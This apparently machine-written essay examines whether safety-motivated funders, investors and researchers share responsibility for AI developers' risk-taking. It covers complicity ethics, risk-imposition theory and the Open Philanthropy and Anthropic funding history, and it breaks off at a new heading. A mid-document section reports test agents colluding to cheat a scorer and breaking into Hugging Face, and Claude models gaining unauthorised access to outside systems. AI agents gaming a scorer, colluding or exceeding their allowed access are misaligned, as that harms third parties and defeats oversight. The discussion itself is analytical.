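# Complicity of Safety-Motivated Funders and Researchers in the Risks AI Developers Impose

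## What does it mean to be complicit in an AI developer's risk-taking?

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, and it arises from knowingly contributing to that wrong or taking part in it. Lawyers developed the idea for people who help with robberies and murders, and philosophers have since applied it to cases such as aid workers who must supply a warlord to reach starving people. In artificial intelligence, the question concerns people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe but have still given money, labour, investment or public trust to the companies building it, mostly in the hope of making those companies safer. Critics say these people share responsibility for the danger, while many of those criticized reply that they have reduced it.

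Joe Carlsmith is one of them. He worked for about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and led its research into how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic might well play an important part in such an outcome, and that private companies should not have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

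Two Anthropic researchers agreed about the danger of AI but made different choices about whether to stay at the company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned and left the industry after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

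Developers are companies that train the most capable general AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety-motivated people, such as Carlsmith, act mainly to reduce the danger from advanced AI, whatever effect their work actually has.

Many safety-motivated people became interested in AI through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good. They came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* says that effective altruists and the overlapping "rationality" community, made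 up of people interested in clear reasoning, also played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, but the commenter is quite uncertain about this.

Effective altruists deciding between malaria nets and AI safety usually ask where the next dollar or working year will do the most good, regardless of who caused the problem. Critics who call some of them complicit in AI risk imply that they contributed to it, and so have a tie to that problem that they do not have to the others.

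### Duties to aid and duties not to harm

A man sees a stranger drowning in a lake and walks on. A woman sells a stranger a boat she knows is unsafe, and the stranger drowns when it sinks. Both could have prevented a death, but most people think the seller broke the stricter duty. She broke a negative duty, which is a duty not to harm people or contribute to harming them. The man failed in a duty to aid, which is a duty to help people whose plight one did not cause.

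Philosophers call the strictness of a duty its stringency. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland say a duty is more stringent the less a person can refuse it by pointing to what she would have to sacrifice or to the good she could do instead, and the more she must sacrifice to put matters right if she fails in it. The walker must save the swimmer even if he ruins his clothes and misses his dinner, but he does not have to enter a current that would probably drown him as well. The seller's duty is much more stringent, and she cannot excuse herself by saying that she needed the money or was going to give it to a hospital.

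The duty not to kill can demand more of a person than the duty to save others, even when her own life is at stake. In *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, Burri and Christie imagine someone who can escape a murderer only by crossing a slope, which would send a mudslide down on two villagers. They write that most moral philosophers think she may not cross, even though she will die. Yet if the mudslide were already on its way and she had nothing to do with it, she would not have to run a real risk of being buried to warn the villagers. Burri and Christie explain the difference by how much freedom each duty leaves her. She can live in almost any way she likes without killing anyone, but having to prevent every early death would leave her little time for anything else.

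### The charge

Complicity involves a third person, such as a friend who lends the boat seller money to keep trading or assures buyers that she is honest. The seller is the principal, who commits the wrong, and the friend is a contributor. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, distinguishes the two by how they affect the world. A contributor does so by affecting what the principal does. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, notes that Anglo-American courts generally treat a proven accomplice as though she had committed the crime herself.

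Lepora and Goodin, in *On complicity and compromise*, limit complicity to secondary contributions that help, or at least could help, cause someone else's wrong. Partners who carry out a wrong together are instead all principals, and each is fully responsible. Someone who pardons a wrong after it is over may have contributed nothing to it, in which case they are not complicit.

With AI, the catastrophe that people fear has not happened, so the alleged wrong has to lie in the exposure to danger. Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm that they have not agreed to bear. The boat seller does this to every customer, including those who reach the far shore. Drivers do it to pedestrians, which is why the charge against developers needs the word "wrongly" in its first line. In full, the charge against safety-motivated contributors runs like this:

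1. AI developers wrongly impose a grave risk on everyone else.
2. Funding, staffing, investing in or vouching for a developer contributes to that risk imposition.
3. The contributors knew this, or should have known it.
4. They had no sufficient justification for contributing.
5. So they breached a negative duty.
6. So they now owe more, by way of reducing the danger, than an uninvolved person does.

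Some critics would define complicity broadly. The forum post *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize...* calls for moral stigma against those who lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it on social media.

Developers mainly dispute the word "wrongly" in premise 1. Anthropic warned of catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI in its share prospectus, but its spokesperson told Nolan that it has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals will compete on safety.

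Carlsmith concedes much of premise 1. He thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with present knowledge, but he does not say that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in the world as it is. He mainly disputes premise 4. A leading developer can do work that few others can, such as safety research on the newest models and credible warnings about what those models do. Carlsmith judges that the value of this work outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He adds that one person's work inside a company could be right even if the company did more harm than good. Coxon evidently found such defences too weak to justify continuing his own work. He acknowledged that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster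 if they stop.

A safety researcher may instead reject premise 2, arguing that her work reduces the danger or that the developer would have hired someone just as good without her. An early donor is more likely to reject premise 3. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so a donor from that time can say that nobody could have foreseen what followed.

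Premise 3 also raises an unsettled legal question. Bazargan-Forward describes a split between those who hold that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and those who think it is enough that she knows her act will help. Safety-motivated people do not want developers to endanger anyone, so almost none of them would count as accomplices under the first view, but more might under the second.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, object to the step from the first four premises to the fifth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, they believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, so they don't accept that a contributor breaches a specially strict duty. They can still call a grant a terrible mistake if it made the world more dangerous. Other philosophers accept that the distinction matters but are unsure whether a funder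 does harm or allows it, since a funder typically enables harm by giving someone else the means.

The last step is also disputed. A consequentialist will say that what a past donor should do today depends on the good she can do today, whatever she did in 2017. Someone who accepts that there was a breach might still think it calls only for an apology. Barry and Øverland observe that an apology is ordinarily enough for rudeness but nowhere near enough for breaking somebody's leg. Premise 6 holds only if complicity in AI risk is more like breaking a leg than like being rude.

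### Money, labour, ownership and credibility

Premise 2 covers four kinds of help. Money means grants and donations, which give the donor no share in the company. Labour means working for a developer, on its products or on their safety. Ownership means holding part of the company, either by investing or by accepting shares as pay. A respected person lends credibility by joining a developer or speaking well of it. This can lead to legitimation, a rise in the developer's standing with the public, recruits, investors or governments because they see that person's support.

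Working for a developer, owning a stake in it and lending it credibility raise different difficulties for the contributor. An employee does not fully control how her labour is used. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* points out that managers can order staff to do research they never signed up for and dismiss those who refuse. An owner gains when the company prospers, so she has a reason to hope that its safety tests come out well. Someone who lends a developer credibility influences what other people believe about it. The same forum post argues that looking serious about safety helps developers recruit idealistic researchers, including researchers who go on to make the systems more powerful.

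One person can contribute in several ways at once. Carlsmith contributes his labour to Anthropic. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares when part of his job might be to judge whether a system was safe. He agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly so he could donate and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to give them up later if he changed his mind. He also recognised that his move would give the company some credibility, and he explained his disagreements with it at length so that readers would not mistake his taking the job for a general endorsement.

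### Wrongness, blame and present duty

Arguments about complicity tend to conflate three questions, even though answering one does not settle the others: whether the act was wrong, whether the person is to blame for it, and what the person owes now.

Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* is about how a person can act wrongly without being to blame. A standard example is the bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. On Lepora and Goodin's account, summarised in Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the teller is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it, because he did not act voluntarily. They treat the aid worker who supplies a warlord to prevent a famine differently. She may be choosing the lesser evil, but they would still say that she contributes to a wrong, despite her good intentions.

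A stricter duty does not always mean heavier blame for breaking it. In an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home uninvited, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. According to Quinn, blame depends far more on a person's motive and the expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. By that standard, a donor who gave money to make AI safer might have breached a very strict duty but deserve rather little blame.

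A person's present duties do not always follow from either. Suppose that the boat seller had good reason to think the hull sound, and discovers the rot a week after the sale. Nobody would blame her for having sold the boat, but most people would expect her to try harder to reach the buyer than they would expect a stranger who happened to hear about it to try. If they are right, she has a remedial duty, which is a duty to prevent, reduce or repair a harm or danger because she helped to bring it about. Suppose instead that she knew about the rot and hoped the buyer would drown, but the buyer scrapped the boat before ever launching it. She would then deserve a great deal of blame but have no danger left to remove.

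Carlsmith has written that if he comes to see his job at Anthropic as a mistake, he hopes to simply admit it and leave. Leaving would end his contribution, but it would not by itself settle whether he owed anything for the work he had already done.

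## Are AI developers doing a wrong that others could share in?

The case against contributors depends on whether the developers themselves are doing wrong, because on most accounts, including Lepora and Goodin's, nobody can be complicit in an act that was not wrong. For example, a passer-by who helps a firefighter break down a door is not an accomplice to burglary, because the firefighter is not committing one.

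Contributing to harm, by contrast, does not require that anyone else did wrong. Suppose the boat seller reasonably believes that her hull is sound, but the friend who delivers the boat has seen the rot and keeps quiet. When the buyer drowns, the friend is not complicit in a wrong by the seller, because she did nothing wrong. He still helped to bring about a death that he could have prevented by speaking up, and most people would say that he breached a negative duty. So clearing a developer does not always clear the people who helped it. If the developer could not have known of the danger, its ignorance does not excuse a contributor who did know. But if the developer knew and had good enough reasons to go ahead, the contributor can usually rely on the same reasons.

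The leading developers cannot plead ignorance today, since they publish warnings about their own technology. They need good enough reasons.

### When is it wrong to put people at risk?

If everyone had a right against all risk from other people, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. The philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis. Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid the problem, but they point out that it could leave a few people bearing all the risk while others get the benefits. Contractualists ask instead whether a rule permitting the risk could be justified to each person who lives under it. Hayenhjelm and Wolff think nobody has yet formulated this approach satisfactorily.

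Judging developers only by total expected deaths could even favour a reckless one. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who shared that belief could argue that a twenty-year delay would lead to as many deaths as taking the risk. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it doesn't consider whether anybody agreed to the risk.

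Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which gives way only when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because pedestrians put up with other people's cars and in return get ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. AI developers can point to medicine and economic growth, which might benefit almost everyone. But the system is harder to call fair, because most people impose no comparable danger on the developers, and the owners stand to gain far more than anyone else. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market while it prepared to sell shares.

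John Oberdiek explains how a risk can wrong someone even if it never injures her. If a neighbour hides traps on some of the paths across a common, a walker who misses them all is unhurt, but she has fewer safe paths and so has lost some control over her own life. For Oberdiek, the neighbour wrongs her if he cannot justify this to her. Nobody can move away from an AI system that might kill everyone, the way people can move away from a dangerous factory. A developer would therefore need to be able to justify the risk even to people who never use its products.

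Oberdiek also considers whose estimate of the danger should count. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, he rejects relying only on what the risk-taker believes, because a careless person may fail to respond to the evidence and so think an act is safe. He also doesn't rely only on how often such accidents happen, because the frequency depends on which past cases one chooses for comparison. With superintelligence there are no past cases. It seems fairest to judge a developer by the evidence it had and how seriously it took that evidence.

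In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes a separate limit based on repair. She argues that it can be wrong to risk even a harm that is repairable in principle if it is too large for anyone to realistically repair. A company can restore a few servers its AI agents damaged, but it could not restore a whole country's hospitals and power grid. After human extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from any repair.

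Some philosophers object more to one party having unchecked power to impose a danger on another than to the danger itself. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe such power in *Who Can Say No?*, writing that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. If unchecked power is part of the wrong, a developer could reduce that wrong by giving an independent body the authority to halt its work, even if this made no model safer.

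AI developers do worst on consent, since nobody has asked the people they put at risk. Lack of consent isn't enough to make imposing a risk wrong, because drivers also endanger others without asking them, and driving is generally acceptable. But it matters much more when the danger is very large.

### What insiders and outside reviewers say about the danger

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and some of his peers also see extinction as possible. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares these statements with a 2022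 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

These numbers are personal judgements, and people who fear AI may be especially likely to take jobs in AI safety. Still, a company cannot easily dismiss a danger that its own alignment lead puts at one in ten. Amodei is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

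Outside reviewers' best guess is that the risk of misalignment in Anthropic's models, meaning that they pursue aims nobody intended, was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), published in August, had also called the risk low. It made eight claims about misalignment, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the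 right to veto the review but made no redactions.

Hubinger and the METR reviewers can both be right, because he was talking about the next decade and they were talking about models that existed in July 2026. But METR's reason for reassurance weakens as the models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On the same day in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing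 its systems twice as fast as the year before.

A developer might reply that it is not imposing Hubinger's 10% risk on anyone yet, since it can stop before its models become that dangerous. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. That promise matters, but keeping it becomes more expensive every year. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A crowd has a complaint against a driver heading toward it, even though he may still brake. Likewise, the people a developer may endanger have a complaint before its models become that dangerous, and a stronger one if the developer has been making it harder for itself to stop.

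### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found one another through a shared software store and set up a message board. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

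Nobody was hurt and, according to Amodei, the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is therefore little evidence about extinction, but it shows that a developer can endanger people who have nothing to do with its tests. It also bears on Oberdiek's point about evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on how a careful company would have interpreted that traffic.

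Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and a fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then told everyone affected and searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts, finding nothing similar or worse. The incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, and the search was thorough once it began, but they are still awkward for a company whose main defence is that it is more careful than its rivals.

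### "Others will build it anyway"

Amodei's version of that defence starts from the fact that many organisations can build powerful AI. They would carry on if Anthropic stayed out, so he thinks the useful question is how to build it. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to copy and attract talented people who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes it makes AI less dangerous overall than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

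People do not usually accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. The boat seller cannot justify a rotten hull by pointing to a rival whose boats are worse. But if people will cross the lake whatever she does, and her boats sink less often than her rival's, she makes her customers safer, and they have a reason to want her in business. Her defence fails if her advertising persuades thousands of people to cross who would otherwise have stayed ashore, or if her success drives the rival to build faster and more carelessly.

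Amodei concedes that something like this can happen. He writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Whether the influence outweighs the acceleration is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Calvin listed $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei replied that some of this was ordinary business, that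 changing the commitments gave Anthropic needed flexibility, and that the company could have handled a few other things on the list better.

Critics also dispute that other developers would carry on regardless. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains about. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Their statements make it harder for each company to treat the others' speed as fixed, but this does not mean that one company could stop the race alone. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own work but not the others', and countries face the same problem.

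Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that China might race ahead but would still pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed, going as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

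Competition can justify developers in moving only as fast as they must to keep up. If Lifland is right that a pause and serious negotiations should come first, the race does not yet excuse the risks taken by developers who skip that step. Anthropic's case is much stronger if Amodei is right that a pause would hand the lead to someone worse. Even then, not every developer can make the same case, because they cannot all be more careful than their rivals.

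### What follows for contributors

If the risk is wrongful, the first premise of the complicity charge holds, and contributors need another reply, such as Carlsmith's view that the good he can do at Anthropic justifies working there. Contributors' good intentions would not excuse the developer, just as the aid worker's good intentions do not make the warlord innocent.

If the race justifies a developer's risk-taking, someone who contributes to that developer is not complicit, because there is no wrong to be complicit in. She might still owe something if disaster followed, just as a hiker who rightly breaks into a mountain hut to survive a blizzard should pay for the door. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) considers this problem for whole industries, asking what is owed to people severely harmed by activities that are risky but highly beneficial to society.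 Someone who joined a developer in 2026 can say that the race was already under way, but someone who helped start it cannot use it as an excuse.

The verdict may also differ between companies. Jacob Coxon thought neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, but he said that staff at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, whereas those at Anthropic understood them and felt locked in a race. Anyone who accepts Amodei's defence might clear Anthropic and condemn its less careful rivals. Two people with the same motives would then be in different moral positions because they had helped different companies. A favourable verdict would not be permanent either. An employee who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary would have to reconsider when it dropped the promise. And if Anthropic's progress makes its rivals move faster, even someone who helps only Anthropic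 may be adding to risks that the others wrongly impose.

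## What did safety-motivated people give to AI developers?

Investors worried about AI bought shares in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, a grantmaker gave money to OpenAI, and people who feared AI took jobs at the companies building it. Much of this help is on public record, but contributors and their critics disagree about whether it made AI more dangerous. The OpenAI grant is the best documented, because the grantmaker published its reasons at the time.

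### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, and most of its work went into advancing the state of the art. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, including making its systems more powerful. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced the grant on the same terms. The couple supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

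Open Philanthropy thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the broader grant.

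Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to groups outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The groups also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing some of the best researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted these criteria best. OpenAI's success at making AI more capable was therefore part of its appeal as a partner. Open Philanthropy expected such groups to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work and for making AI risk a respectable subject. It also expected them to help shape the policy debate if transformative AI seemed near. Through a close relationship, it hoped to learn about the field and meet leading researchers.

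Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making this grant much larger than its others in the area. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted ten-year plans, so it valued being in a position to respond to events more than any single research project. Because OpenAI had other large donors, Open Philanthropy was not worried about providing too much of OpenAI's income.

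Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it said it would not be surprised by new ones.

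The published case for the grant does not discuss whether strengthening OpenAI might bring dangerous AI sooner. That risk later became critics' main complaint about the grant.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates. It had also consulted other organisations, including safety groups and other AI laboratories. How much Dario Amodei and Christiano influenced the decision is not public.

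The $30 million grant, paid over three years, was large for OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was a little over $30 million. One annual payment would have covered almost a third of that. In 2019, before the three years were up, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times the size of the grant.

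### The promised review and Karnofsky's later view

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the term, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and how closely the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

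The term ended in 2020. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the final review, and people who have searched for it have not found it. Its grants database apparently shows no further grant to OpenAI. OpenAI had much less need of another grant after it created a profit-making arm in 2019, because it could then raise far more from investors than from a charity. That is a more ordinary explanation than the one some readers infer, which is that OpenAI failed the test. Open Philanthropy may also have carried out a review and kept it private.

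The closest thing to a public verdict on the OpenAI grant is Karnofsky's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT launched. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the grant might have done harm. Karnofsky disagreed that it had been harmful on balance, but added that he didn't know and called the question "highly debatable". He accepted that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents and that it probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place.

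He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record. He said that much of the grant's purpose was to involve Open Philanthropy in OpenAI's early decisions, at a crucial time for OpenAI's governance, and that this had brought benefits. Someone could therefore think that OpenAI had been bad for the world but that the grant had been good, because OpenAI would have been worse without it.

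Karnofsky did not think a philanthropist could avoid every unintended harm, but he thought it irresponsible to enter a field on a badly mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake. By that standard, the grant should be judged by what Open Philanthropy could have found out in 2017. In the same interview, he said he was less keen than many newcomers to the subject on choosing a favourite developer and helping it race ahead, and more interested in getting rival developers to cooperate to avoid disaster.

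Karnofsky had a conflict of interest when he spoke to Patel, because he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, told its audience about this conflict when it interviewed him. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because of his wife's part in starting Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Karnofsky spoke to Patel ten months before the board dismissed and then reinstated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he could not have considered what that episode showed about the board's power.

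### Early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in AI developers years before Open Philanthropy's grant. Fortune (2020) describes him as an early investor in DeepMind. He also served as a director of the company, which Google bought in 2014.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Tallinn regarded AI as a threat and invested in the hope of steering it towards safety. He put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. The strategy makes sense if the companies would have found investors anyway and a worried shareholder can influence them more than an indifferent one would. Tallinn later decided that it had been doomed. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people who had concerns in private avoided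 acting on them in public.

By then he had also backed Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman had also clashed personally. Amodei needed money for the new company and approached Tallinn early in 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026).

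In May of that year, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Polaris Ventures). Anthropic did not state in the announcement how much each had invested.

Anthropic said it would use the money it raised in 2021 for research on making large AI systems more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback. It also said that this research would need a great deal of computing power, and Amodei described the goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them. The company expected to concentrate on research at first. Anyone who invested in 2021 could therefore know that Anthropic intended to build powerful models as well as study their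 safety, even if few would have predicted how quickly it would become a giant business.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX spent about $500 million on non-voting shares, which gave it little formal say over the company. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX invested only after Anthropic was well under way, though people sometimes list Bankman-Fried among the investors who got it started. Bankman-Fried's reasons for investing are less clear than Tallinn's or Moskovitz's. FTX collapsed at the end of 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for more than $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

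Moskovitz gave up any personal profit from his Anthropic shares. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report, which says that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit early in 2025, though their spokesman would not name it. The shares would have been worth billions of dollars when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Moskovitz had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. He told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, and he is now the largest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety.

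Tallinn went further in December 2026, telling the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years unless AI remained under human control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on training new models, although people could keep using existing ones. He is particularly worried that AI is helping to build better AI, which he said "needs to stop". He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

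Critics have often asked Tallinn why he invests in something he fears. He has answered that they tend to assume, wrongly, that without his money AI would have arrived much later or not at all. But he has also called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, in which a person should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. A general policy among worried investors of funding AI companies could change a lot, even if each investor changes little.

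Wei Dai, a computer engineer who shares many of the same worries about AI, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. When someone later pointed out how much good he could have done with the returns, he said he did not regret it. He thought well-meaning people often make things worse, and he struggled to find anyone whose strategy he trusted enough to support with the extra money.

Anthropic's first round raised $124 million, and ordinary commercial investors eventually supplied far larger sums. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025. By the time of the IPO, Amazon and Google together held stakes worth about $316 billion.

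### Who went to work for the developers

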